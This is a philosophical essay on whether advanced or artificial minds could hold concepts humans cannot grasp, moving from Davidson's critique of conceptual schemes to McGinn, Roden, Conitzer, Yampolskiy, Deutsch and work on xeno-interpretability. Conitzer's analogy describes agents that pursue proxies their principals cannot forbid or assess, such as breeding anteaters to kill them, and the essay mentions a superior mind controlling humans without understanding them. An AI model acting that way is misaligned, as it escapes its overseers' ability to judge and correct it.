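Davidson attacked the idea that different peoples or periods see the world through different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories that organise experience. He found it suspicious that its proponents describe the alien schemes so well. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, wrote that the metaphysics of the Hopi language couldn't "be calibrated" with that of English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

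Davidson begins by identifying a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, since a French speaker and an English speaker may well think alike. A completely alien scheme would then be a language in which we could not translate any significant range of sentences.

Davidson believed that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He didn't think he could settle the question by simply assuming this, because that would make translatability part of the definition of a language. He pointed out that speech and thought are closely linked. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing it, and we could hardly credit him with such a specific belief unless we could translate his words.

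Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated its words correctly. This argument seems too quick. If the Saturnian had talked sense to us for years about everything else, we would have a fairly good reason to believe it about Plutonian.

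To avoid the quick argument, a believer in alien schemes needs a test for whether something is a language that doesn't depend on our being able to translate it. Davidson finds two candidates in the literature: whether it organises the world or our experience of it, and whether it fits either of them.

The first fails because you can organise only a collection of things. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you wouldn't know how to organise the closet itself without touching them. A language that organised familiar items such as mountains, cabbages and stubbed toes would have to pick out the same items as ours does, so we could translate a good deal of it.

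As for fitting, a theory that fits all the possible evidence is just a true theory. So an alien scheme would be one that is "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson asks whether we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of that. He appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of the form

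*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* translates *s* into the language in which we are stating the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we have no grasp of truth in a language that is independent of translating it, so the phrase "true but not translatable" has no clear meaning.

This is the weakest step. The Plutonians could write out Tarski's statements for Plutonian in their own language, even if we couldn't write them out in English. Tarski's condition ties truth to translation into the language of whoever is giving the theory, which need not be ours. We also seem to understand the claim that a sealed letter in an unknown script contains a truth. Davidson might say that we understand it only because we imagine someone translating the letter for us, but the dispute is about whether someone always could.

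### Partial failure and the principle of charity

Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately, and he brings in the principle of charity only there. He accepts that translation sometimes fails, as when one language has a word that no expression in another matches. We can say clearly what is missing in such cases because the rest of the translation works. (Kuhn's "local" incommensurability is much the same.) But Davidson denies that such failures could ever show that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

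We can't tell what a stranger's words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have misjudged where it is, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

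With a complete stranger, we have to do this for every word at once, which Davidson calls radical interpretation. He thinks we can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before we know what it means. We then look for what we believe is happening when the speaker holds it true, and take the sentence to mean that. This assumes the speaker is usually right, though we allow for mistakes we can explain.

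Suppose a crew finds a device of unknown origin on an asteroid, sending out short radio signals. They call the most common one "tiv" and record it 200 times in a month. On 190 of those occasions a boulder is passing in front of the sun, so they guess that "tiv" means "a boulder is in front of the sun". That makes the signaller wrong ten times. Then they notice that on eight of those ten occasions a cloud of dust had dimmed the sunlight. If "tiv" means "the sunlight has dimmed", the signaller was right 198 times out of 200, so this translation is more charitable. The crew can explain the other two errors by frost on the device's sensor, so they accept them as errors.

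The crew need charity to rule out bad translations as well as to choose between two good guesses. They could have taken "tiv" to mean "the sunlight has brightened" and concluded that the signaller was wrong all 200 times. The record of signals and events would be exactly the same. They can reject this translation only by assuming that the signaller mostly gets things right, and without that assumption "tiv" could mean anything.

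The crew can use charity to work out what the signals mean if they mean something, but not to establish whether they have found a thinker, since a light meter connected to a transmitter would produce the same record. They would need much more evidence, such as signals that combine in new ways, or a signal that takes back an earlier "tiv" once the frost has melted.

Davidson argues that nothing forces the crew to say whether a signaller that disagrees with them has different concepts or different beliefs, so they could never have grounds to judge that its concepts were radically unlike theirs. But he says it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. He therefore gives no list of universals, but claims that we will find broad agreement with anyone we can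 interpret.

One might object that an interpreter who has to find agreement learns nothing by finding it. Davidson would answer that there is no fact about what the signaller believes beyond what the best interpretation of all the evidence assigns to it. His whole position depends heavily on this answer, which critics attack as verificationist.

Charity also extends to desires. In the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that an interpreter must fit the other's desires to some extent to his own values. The crew can make sense of the signaller as having desires only if they find that it wants things they can see some point in wanting, such as a supply of energy. This condition is much weaker than the claim that superior minds would share our values, since an invader who wants our iron would meet it.

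### Belief and the possibility of error

In "Rational Animals" (1982) and in later essays, Davidson argued that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that a belief may be false. A man who thinks there is a dragon in the closet opens the door, sees no dragon and is surprised. He has discovered that what he thought differs from what is so, and he could only do that if he already had the idea that the two can differ. An earthworm that eats poison has made no mistake in this sense, since it never classified the poison as food and was only responding to a stimulus.

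Davidson also held that a creature gets this idea only by communicating with others. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each monkey learns to react to another's scream as it would to the lion. Suppose that in poor light a monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. A second monkey that sees both the lion and the wrong reaction has an example of a mistake, and the troop may develop a way of responding to mistakes. A monkey on its own could suffer for its wrong reaction but would have nothing to compare that reaction with. Davidson calls this arrangement of two creatures and a common object "triangulation".

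If Davidson is right, every thinker has at least one thing in common with us, which is that it has learned from dealing with others in a shared world that it might be wrong. Vervaeke's argument about finite minds led to a similar limited common measure, but Davidson's argument does not assume anything about limited memory or time.

The link with language is the most disputed part of the argument. In *Davidson on Believers*, the philosopher Adina Roskies concludes that, on the most plausible readings of Davidson's argument, experiments can refute one premise or another. Shanahan adopted the distinction between how things seem and how they are from "Rational Animals", but saw no need to accept that it depends on language. Dropping the language requirement would let some animals count as thinkers, but it would hardly weaken the hope that superior minds would be commensurable with ours.

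A bigger difficulty comes from Davidson's own example of a robot built for survival, which he uses to show how much a creature can do without thinking. The robot moves about, finds energy, defends itself against enemies and learns to tell many things apart. A vastly better robot of the same kind might outmanoeuvre us in every conflict and still have no thoughts in his sense, so his argument wouldn't apply to it. Even if no mind could be wholly unintelligible, something that wasn't a mind could be, and we might be just as worried about it.

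### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could never understand much of our science, though what it describes would still exist. There might likewise be minds that surpass ours as ours surpass theirs, and truths that only those minds could grasp. Nagel calls denying this a form of idealism, because it makes what exists depend on what we can think about, and he attributes the view to Davidson.

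Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies on Davidson's behalf with the example of a child who knows the rules of chess. One player resigns because the other could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this to the child and demonstrate it on the board, but the child still can't follow, even though the explanation uses only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move". Davidson claimed that we could translate every truth into our language, and he could accept that we couldn't understand some of the translations.

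In *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, a shorter version of the same defence, the child can follow a justification for checkmate in two moves but not in four. If the losing side always has 30 legal replies, a complete proof of mate in two has 30 lines to check, and a proof of mate in four has 27,000 (30 × 30 × 30). A child might not see, as a good player would, that most of those lines are alike.

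This answers the charge of idealism against Davidson if length is the only obstacle to understanding. But the nine-year-olds seem to lack the concepts of our science and to be unable to acquire them. (Colin McGinn and David Roden have argued that we may be in that position ourselves.) Another problem with the defence is that if nobody like us could understand the English translation of a superior mind's thought, only the superior mind could tell that it was a translation. Davidson refused to take the Saturnian's word that he was translating Plutonian, so he could hardly take a superior mind's word for this. And a text in our own vocabulary that we can't follow gives us very little to reason with, although we might still check parts of it.

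### Verificationism and the lion

A verificationist thinks a claim has no meaning unless some possible evidence would count for or against it. Davidson's argument looks verificationist because he infers that there is no mind from our inability to detect one.

Davidson wrote in one essay that "what we could not interpret is not thought", and said in another that a computer thinks only if a human interpreter could understand its thinking. He was much less strict about truth in general, and wasn't a verificationist about it. He pointed out that if the world ended suddenly and without warning, nobody would ever know that it had, yet we understand perfectly well what it would be for this to happen.

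A defender could say that to have a belief is to fit a certain pattern of speech and action, just as something is money because of how people use it. On this view, beliefs are not hidden objects that an interpreter might fail to find. If nobody could ever spend a piece of paper, it wouldn't be money whose value we had failed to notice. This is a respectable view of belief, but a banknote doesn't have to be spendable in our shops, and it's hard to see why a thought must be interpretable by us in particular.

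If the Plutonians interpret one another, correct one another's mistakes and live in a shared world, they have everything that triangulation requires without any human involvement. (Vervaeke's appeal to mutual recognition had the same gap.) So the argument supports at most the claim that any mind must be intelligible to some other mind. It is also open to Barry Stroud's general complaint that arguments of this type may show only what we have to believe.

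Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion seems to contradict Davidson directly, but a defender of Davidson has a good answer. We share the lion's surroundings and some of its needs, so if its roars were really speech, we ought to be able to connect some of them with water, heat, gazelles and rival lions, as the crew did with the dimming light. If we found no such connections after years of study, we would have no reason to say that the lion was talking.

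Wittgenstein may have meant something else, however. In the same passage he describes a traveller in a strange country who has mastered the language and still can't "find his feet" with the people. We might likewise translate the lion's sentences and fail to see why it said them, or what was supposed to be funny. On this reading Wittgenstein doesn't disagree with Davidson. Davidson gives us a reason to expect that we could translate some of what a speaker says, and Wittgenstein warns that we might still not understand the speaker. We could easily be able to translate a superior mind's sentences and still not see why it said them.

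### When only one side can interpret the other

Davidson says in a parenthesis that he will neglect possible asymmetries in translation. But we most need to consider them for superior minds, because such a mind might interpret us easily while we could not interpret it at all.

Some of his argument survives. If interpretation requires charity, then a superior mind that interprets us must judge most of our beliefs to be true, and so must share them. We would know that it believed rivers run downhill and people need water to live, even if we had never understood a word it said. These shared beliefs might be only a tiny part of what it thought, but they would provide a common measure that it could use if it chose to speak to us.

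We might also get evidence that it understood us. Suppose it switches off a light when we ask, whether we ask in English, Hindi or Morse code. That is good evidence that it understands the request, and we have also begun to interpret it, because we now take it to know what we want and to be willing to do it. Any sign that it understands us would let us begin to understand it. Without such a sign, we would have no reason to believe that it understood us, though it still might.

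But a superior mind could perhaps predict and control us as complicated physical systems, without interpreting us. Davidson himself says that someone could copy a person molecule by molecule, know everything about the copy's biology and physics, and have no idea what it was thinking. A superior mind that dealt with us in that way wouldn't need charity, so we couldn't infer that it agreed with us about anything.

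### Interpreting artificial minds

Davidson discussed computers in two essays from 1990. He thought a text conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, could show that a machine used English grammar correctly and gave sensible answers, but not that it meant anything by its words. To find that out, an interpreter would have to see how the words were connected with things in the world, and those connections would need the right history. A machine that had never had anything to do with dogs couldn't mean dog by "dog".

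Davidson also complained that a computer which gives the time of a flight from Turin doesn't know what a flight is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Current language models can discuss flights and days of the week at length, so a lack of background information is no longer a good reason to deny that they have beliefs. His demand for the right history is harder to assess. A model that learns only from text gets the word "dog" from people who have met dogs, and Davidson doubted that such second-hand contact was enough.

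In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that philosophers can relax demands like this one. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. Programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to human assessors' scores. Lucie asks what makes "550" a judgement about her creditworthiness. The bank can show her ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, but none of that answers her question.

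Cappelen and Dever answer it with externalism, the view that what a state means depends partly on things outside the system, such as the history that produced it. They argue that existing versions of externalism are too closely fitted to human beings, and that we should keep the general idea without the parts that only make sense for creatures like us. Davidson was also a kind of externalist, but his interpreter chooses the interpretation that makes the speaker right most often, whereas Cappelen and Dever would choose among theories of meaning by how much knowledge they give the *interpreter*. If treating "550" as a judgement of credit risk lets the bank learn about credit risk from the score, that counts in favour of treating it that way.

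This makes it much easier to say that a strange machine's outputs mean something, because the machine no longer has to resemble a person, but it also makes the result less impressive. Lucie points to one neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that shows about her. The bank tells her it doesn't mean anything on its own. She can understand the verdict and still have no access to any reasons behind it, so she can translate the output but do very little to assess it.

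In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares Davidson's programme with one from the same period by David Lewis, which gives the interpreter more evidence. Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's tries to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them, including what goes on inside the head. Chalmers thinks Lewis's version suits AI better, because researchers can study the mechanisms inside a neural network.

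On Lewis's terms, a mind whose behaviour baffled us might still be intelligible from the inside, so we should be slower to conclude that there is no mind. But Davidson had warned that knowing a computer's program completely doesn't tell us what any of its states are about. Someone who found a state inside the asteroid device that always came before "tiv" would still need charity to decide whether it stood for dimming or brightening.

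## The case that advanced minds could have concepts humans cannot reach

Several philosophers and computer scientists disagree with Davidson, who thought that we couldn't recognise something as thought unless we could interpret it. They hold that the limits of human concepts are only facts about humans, and that another mind could have concepts no human could ever acquire. Nobody can teach a rat about prime numbers. Human brains evolved too, and it would be surprising if ours were the first that could form every concept there is.

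This position doesn't directly contradict the hopeful claim, since a mind with thousands of concepts we can't form could still share our arithmetic. But if it did most of its important thinking with those other concepts, the shared arithmetic would be of little use to us.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its standard definition in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding it. Aristotle had no concept of a gene, but he wasn't cognitively closed to genes, because his type of mind can acquire the concept. Closure also doesn't make a property unreal or magical, since another type of mind may understand it easily.

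McGinn's example is a mind of the kind David Hume thought humans have, in which every idea is a copy of something sensed. Such a mind could never form the concept of an electron, even though electrons would affect it all the time.

He thinks we are in that position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but we can't find it by introspecting, which reveals experiences but nothing about the brain, or by examining the brain, where we find tissue and electrical activity but no experiences. We can also postulate things we don't observe, but he argues that explaining what we observe in a brain would only ever require more physical things of the same general sort. So we never arrive at the property that links the brain to experience.

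The last step is doubtful, since physicists have arrived at very strange concepts by trying to explain ordinary observations. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a related objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They argue that being unable to understand a true theory intuitively doesn't imply being unable to represent it. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can work out that it has 16 corners with four edges meeting at each, and therefore 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. If the true theory of consciousness were like this, we could state and test it and still feel baffled. A superior mind whose theories baffled us in this way could still give us reasons we could check.

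Uriah Kriegel has argued that we aren't closed to the solution to the mind–body problem, while *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against him. But our ability to state the problem may matter more for the question about superior minds. A rat can't even state a problem about prime numbers. If a superior mind had concepts that were closed to us, we similarly might not even know which questions they answered.

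### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

McGinn argued for one particular limit on human minds, while the British philosopher David Roden asks whether anything limits how strange our successors could be. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) took up the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence because it forces us to consider what might come after humanity. He defines posthumans by their independence. In *Disconnection at the limit*, Roden (2018) counts a robot as part of humanity in a wide sense as long as its existence depends on what it does for people. If it came to act and survive outside this wider humanity, it would be posthuman. Only agents qualify, so a discarded phone is not posthuman even though it no longer serves human purposes. Roden deliberately leaves open what a posthuman would think or feel.

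Some philosophers believe we can know in advance, by reflecting on human experience or social life, certain conditions that anything able to act for reasons must meet. It might have to be interpretable, as Davidson thought, or belong to a community whose members ask one another for reasons. The review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why this view is attractive. If agents are by nature speakers who share a world, posthumans would have to share it too, and we might be able to understand their view of it even if it differed from ours. Roden calls this position bounded posthumanism and instead defends unbounded posthumanism, which rejects all such conditions.

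One of his reasons is that philosophers who claim to know the structure any experience must have usually learned it by reflecting on their own, and much of our experience escapes reflection. You can see that two very similar reds differ when they are side by side, but if you see one of them alone a minute later, you may be unable to say which it is. If reflection doesn't settle what our own experience is like, it can hardly settle what every agent's must be like.

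His other main objection is to the condition that an agent must be interpretable in principle. Requiring a human interpreter seems arbitrary, and if any ideal interpreter counts, the condition is uninformative until someone specifies what that interpreter can do.

He also describes a "hyperplastic agent", which can make precise changes to any part of its own mechanism. Suppose it wants to keep its belief that storms are dangerous while it rewrites a million connections elsewhere. If Davidson was right that no strict laws connect physical states with beliefs, the agent can't calculate whether the belief will survive the change. It might therefore stop describing itself in terms of beliefs and desires, and manage itself in a way we have no words for. We would then fail to interpret it, however charitably we tried.

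This argument ingeniously turns Davidson's ideas against him, but the agent could easily avoid the problem by making the change, asking itself whether storms are dangerous, and undoing the change if it got the wrong answer. It would also need something fairly stable to guide its choice of changes, and that might look to us much like a desire.

Roden concludes that we could find out what posthumans are like only by meeting them, making them or becoming them. According to the publisher's summary of Roden's *Posthuman Life*, we can't anticipate how posthumans will assess the world because we aren't posthuman. This makes it hard to decide whether to make them, since we would get the relevant evidence only afterwards.

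Roden's arguments seriously weaken any claim to have proved that every possible agent must be intelligible to us, but they give much less support to the claim that some agent would be unintelligible. We know of no limit to how strange posthumans could be, but there may still be one, and we can't infer from our ignorance how strange they are likely to be. If Roden is right, confident pessimism is as hard to justify as confident optimism. His arguments also barely affect the case for convergent universals, since those allow for exceptions.

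### If humans served ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to show how hard it would be to instruct an AI that had options we couldn't conceive of. He can't give an example of such an option, because any he described would be one a human had conceived of. So he supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, and writes a series of memoirs by those humans.

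In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, as an ant might ask them to. They never study disease, so when one strikes they can only carry on with their work while colonies collapse. In the second, they have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on farms, release them next to the colonies and kill them, though not always in time. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, since they have no concept of an anteater farm.

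In later memoirs, the humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants. When they may only give information, they tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. When they may act only in ways that an ant would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. With fewer restrictions, they fill other planets with laboratories to defend the ants, who have to stay on Earth because the Ant Hill is sacred. Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel near the speed of light.

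Conitzer's analogy is mainly an argument against commensurability in the sense of translation. The humans can't express infection in any terms that the ants have or could learn. The ants also can't assess what the humans do, so they can't tell a drug from an anteater farm until they see the results, and perhaps not even then. Practical address is still partly possible, because the two species can communicate about food and predators. The humans and ants in the story therefore have some common measure, but it is useless for the things that matter most.

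In the last memoir, the Council understands relativity, has studied the ants closely and means well, but it still doesn't know what they would want. Conitzer suggests that the question may have no answer, since an ant that understood space travel would be very unlike an ant. Similarly, a superior mind couldn't carry out our wishes on a subject we were incapable of having wishes about, however intelligent and well-meaning it was.

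The weak point is the choice of ants, because explanation can't give an ant a new concept, while people learn new concepts from one another all the time. A farmer in 1700 knew nothing about bacteria, but a visitor from our time with a microscope could have taught him a good deal in a few weeks. Even if a superior mind knew far more than we do, we would be in the ants' position only if we couldn't learn its concepts.

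Conitzer considers this reply and agrees that people could go much further with language, culture and some help from AI, but he doubts we can be confident that nothing important lies beyond what we can learn. He cites our limited intuitive understanding of quantum physics, even after a century, as possible evidence of a limit. But physicists agree closely on how to calculate with quantum theory, and they test its predictions with great precision. Their difficulty with intuition looks more like our trouble picturing a four-dimensional cube than an ant's trouble understanding infection.

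In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) argues that artificial minds could be harder for us to understand than any animal. We share needs, dangers and a long evolutionary history with every animal. When a bee stings someone who swats at it, we understand why, because we also fight back when attacked. A machine might have no kin, might not age, and could copy its own mind, so Minai expects that its thoughts and values could be incomprehensible to us.

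Yet Minai also argues that any generally intelligent agent would need curiosity and an urge to preserve itself, both familiar human motives. He recommends building machines that work more like animals, so that they and humans could understand each other. If that would help, the incomprehensibility he fears depends largely on how engineers build the machines rather than on intelligence itself.

### Limits of memory and time

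In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove the limit mathematically. In his earlier argument, he counted the possible states of a mind. Here he argues that a superintelligent AI would make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that no human could completely understand some of the accurate explanations it did give.

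Yampolskiy imagines a lending program that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision, but a complete explanation would just be a copy of the program. He argues that we can't always find a shorter explanation that loses nothing, because no method can shorten every message without losing information. For instance, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. Two of the eight would have to share an abbreviation, and a reader couldn't tell which was meant.

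The mathematics is right, but the argument applies to every mind. Yampolskiy himself points out that people can't explain how they recognise faces. By the standard of complete accuracy, you have never understood why a friend bought a coat, because you can't list everything in her brain that contributed. If a superior mind is incomprehensible only in this sense, you can still reason with it, as you can with your friend. His appeal to Gödel's theorem, that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system, has a similar flaw, because a superior mind couldn't prove those statements in that system either.

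A comparison between kinds of computing machine comes nearer to what he needs. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether the brackets in a formula balance, and it is restarted for each of eleven inputs, which range from one opening bracket to eleven. Two of these inputs must leave it in the same state, say three brackets and eight. If three closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Extra time won't help. A machine that can keep an unlimited tally can do the task, so the two machines differ in kind.

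Yampolskiy suggests that superintelligent machines would be to us roughly as a more powerful class of machine is to a weaker one. But a person can keep a tally on paper, and with enough paper and time could carry out any procedure that a computer can. Alan Turing modelled his universal machine on a clerk calculating by hand in this way. Yampolskiy concedes the point when he says that humans would be in the same class as superintelligent machines "theoretically, given infinite time", though not in practice. He also mentions the possibility of machines that could compute what no Turing machine can, which would be different in kind, but nobody knows how to build one. He therefore gives good reasons to expect an enormous difference in capacity, but not a difference in kind.

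An enormous difference in capacity could still prevent us from understanding an advanced mind. Someone who checked one step of an argument every second would need about 32,000 years to check a trillion steps. Yampolskiy notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. We get around this limit by grouping things. You can remember a sentence of a hundred letters because you remember words, and mathematicians can follow a long proof because they prove a lemma once and then use it as a single step. Whether we could follow a superior mind's thinking would therefore depend on whether that thinking could be divided into pieces small enough for us to handle.

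Some concepts might not break down into simpler ones. Suppose a machine sorts objects into two groups using 30 yes-or-no facts about each, and no rule simpler than a complete table describes the sorting. The table would have 2^30 rows, a little over a billion, and reading it at one row a second would take 34 years. We could apply the concept perfectly by looking up the right row, but neither we nor the machine could see a simpler feature that the objects in a group share, because there isn't one. The machine would still have an advantage if it could use the whole table at once as part of a larger thought.

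### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts much the same facts about computation but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. He argues that an advanced mind could surpass us only in speed and memory, and that we can make up for a lack of either with tools, as people have done since they invented writing.

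He is therefore not persuaded by the comparison with rats and ants. He thinks that once a species can create explanations, that ability has no natural stopping point, and he finds a similar jump in the history of numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. He also thinks that believing in a part of reality we could never explain is like believing in the supernatural, since one could put any god there.

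His last argument doesn't work against McGinn. A property that our minds are closed to could still be natural, and other minds could study it. We might even have evidence of it if a machine kept making successful predictions with a concept that none of us could learn. That evidence would put some limits on what we could say about the property, and we have no such limits with Zeus.

Being able to carry out a computation is also different from being able to explain it. A clerk could carry out every step of a program that plays go and never learn why any of its moves were good. Deutsch knows this, so he relies on human creativity as well as on computation. But he admits that nobody understands creativity well enough to program it, and there is no theorem about explanation comparable to Turing's results about computation. People have explained a great many things, including many they once thought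 inexplicable, and this is fairly good evidence that human understanding can extend very far. It can't show that we could understand everything, because any concepts we were unable to grasp would not appear among the things we have explained.

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, that might help us very little in practice. If a machine proposed to change the atmosphere next year, and fully understanding its reasons would take ten thousand years of study, we would be no better placed to object than the ants were. We could divide the work, as engineers do when no single person understands every part of an aeroplane, and a community might then be commensurable with a mind that none of its members could understand alone. We could also add memory to our own brains, which Conitzer excludes by assumption and Deutsch would welcome. But if people had to change a great deal to understand the machine,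 it would be commensurable with our successors, and those of us who hadn't changed might have trouble understanding them.

Deutsch's claim is most reassuring about people's ability to assess results. With machine-written mathematics, people may increasingly be able to verify a result before they can explain why it is true.

### Meanings that humans cannot express

So far "alien" has meant several things. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate these meanings to ask whether language models have concepts that we lack. They open with *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about a planet covered by a sentient ocean. Generations of scientists have classified the huge shapes that the ocean throws up and found plenty of order in them, but nobody knows what part the shapes play in its thinking.

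Pierucci and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a mind could be alien.

- Its capabilities could far exceed ours, on dimensions such as planning or scientific skill that we can still recognise and measure.
- Its goals could differ from ours and still be ones that we can describe.
- Its ideas could be ones that we were unlikely to think of but can understand once we hear them.
- It could use distinctions for which human beings have no adequate concept.

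A distinction that humans can't express has been called a "xeno-representation". A mind could be vastly superior to ours without having any, and a fairly stupid one could have many. Much writing on superintelligence is about capability, so it gives us no particular reason to expect xeno-representations.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that there is room for meanings humans can't express. A network could in principle distinguish any group of its internal states from the rest. A device with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, and there are 2^1024 ways to sort them into two groups, or about 10^308. Humans will never describe more than a tiny fraction of these. If the states form a continuum, the possible groupings outnumber all the finite descriptions anyone could ever write. But having this many possible groupings doesn't show that a system has thoughts beyond our reach,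 since ten light switches have them too. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the groupings are arbitrary and mean nothing to the model. They say it is an open empirical question whether a trained model uses any that we can't express.

To find concepts humans cannot reach, they would look for a structure inside a model that recurs in many contexts and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it. The structure would be a candidate if every description of its meaning was poor or kept changing while the structure itself stayed the same. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Something upsets an expectation" roughly covers all these cases, but the feature might represent something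 more exact. They also ask what could lie halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. We have no answer, but a model that stores both as points in the same space has a midpoint between them, which might or might not affect what the model does.

Researchers have so far found mostly familiar concepts inside language models, such as sentiment, truth and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is partly because researchers usually choose a human concept first and then search for it. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the current findings as a complete list, but it isn't evidence that the models contain other concepts.

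A more basic difficulty is that their definition doesn't distinguish concepts humans lack from concepts we couldn't acquire. Kuhn lacked Aristotle's concept of motion until he learned it. If researchers knew what activated the strange feature, what it resembled and what it did, they might be well on the way to learning a new concept in the same way. Pierucci and colleagues reply that we could have all this information and still have no translation, and they may be right. But a structure that no researcher had understood for thirty years might make sense to the next one, so their tests could show that we lack a concept but could never quite show that we are unable to acquire it.

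In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner object to calling language models an "alien intelligence". They think people who use the label assume, without establishing, that the models' behaviour is obviously intelligent and that the process behind it is very unlike ours. A system that had memorised the answers could behave in the same way, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is intelligent, let alone what kind of intelligence it has. They would resist the term until someone explains what it means and how to test for it inside a model. They tentatively suggest that language models may have learned some representations and computations similar to the ones people use, and so may serve as partial models of human thinking.

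This doesn't prove that the models aren't alien, and Millière and Buckner don't claim it does. The tests in *Xeno-Interpretability* are a reasonable attempt at the sort of criterion they asked for, applied to single representations instead of whole minds. The two views are also more compatible than their vocabulary suggests. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a model's concepts and ours, because people wrote most of what it learned from. A model could share most of its concepts with us and still rely on a few that nobody has managed to put into words, and we could use the many shared concepts to start asking about those few.

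## The case that all reasoners converge on the same rules

A language model shares many of our concepts because people wrote the text it learned from. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we would share concepts even with aliens who had never heard of us. He thought we could converse with such aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak", but they include a mechanism by which unrelated minds could arrive at the same ideas, which a claim of convergence needs.

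### Simple ideas and scarce resources

Minsky once set out to examine every possible computing process, starting with the simplest. He used the format that Turing devised in 1936, in which a machine is a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow got through a few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

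He explained this by what he called the sparseness principle: if two simple processes give similar results, the results will probably be identical. There are very few short lists of rules, so two of them are unlikely to give results that are almost the same but not quite. Any mind that develops by trying simple ideas before complicated ones should find ordinary counting long before it finds some strange alternative.

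Arithmetic is also very hard to alter slightly. If you decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. You could use this system for a six-hour clock, but you couldn't count sheep with it, because adding sheep to a flock could lower the count.

The principle would help the crew interpret "tiv". Two meanings might fit every signal they had recorded, but one would usually be much simpler, and the sender would probably have found that one first.

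Minsky also argued that because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, intelligent aliens would break problems into subgoals, describe things by their parts, look for causes, remember similar problems, budget their resources, plan before filling in details, and keep track of their own welfare. He expected them to think in terms of objects because a mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole could never learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 possible combinations, about a quadrillion, so such a mind would never see the same thing twice.

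Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every intelligent problem-solver must use subgoals, but said nobody had found another idea of comparable power. He also conceded that his arguments might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, while it was still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings, so they may not help us understand superior minds. He hoped that even very advanced aliens would still keep track of the time and space they used, and that we could at least talk to them about that.

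The experiment is also limited because Minsky and Bobrow tested machines written in a single format, and the format determines which machines are short. Somebody could design a format in which counting took more rules than something bizarre.

### Whole numbers, spheres and practice

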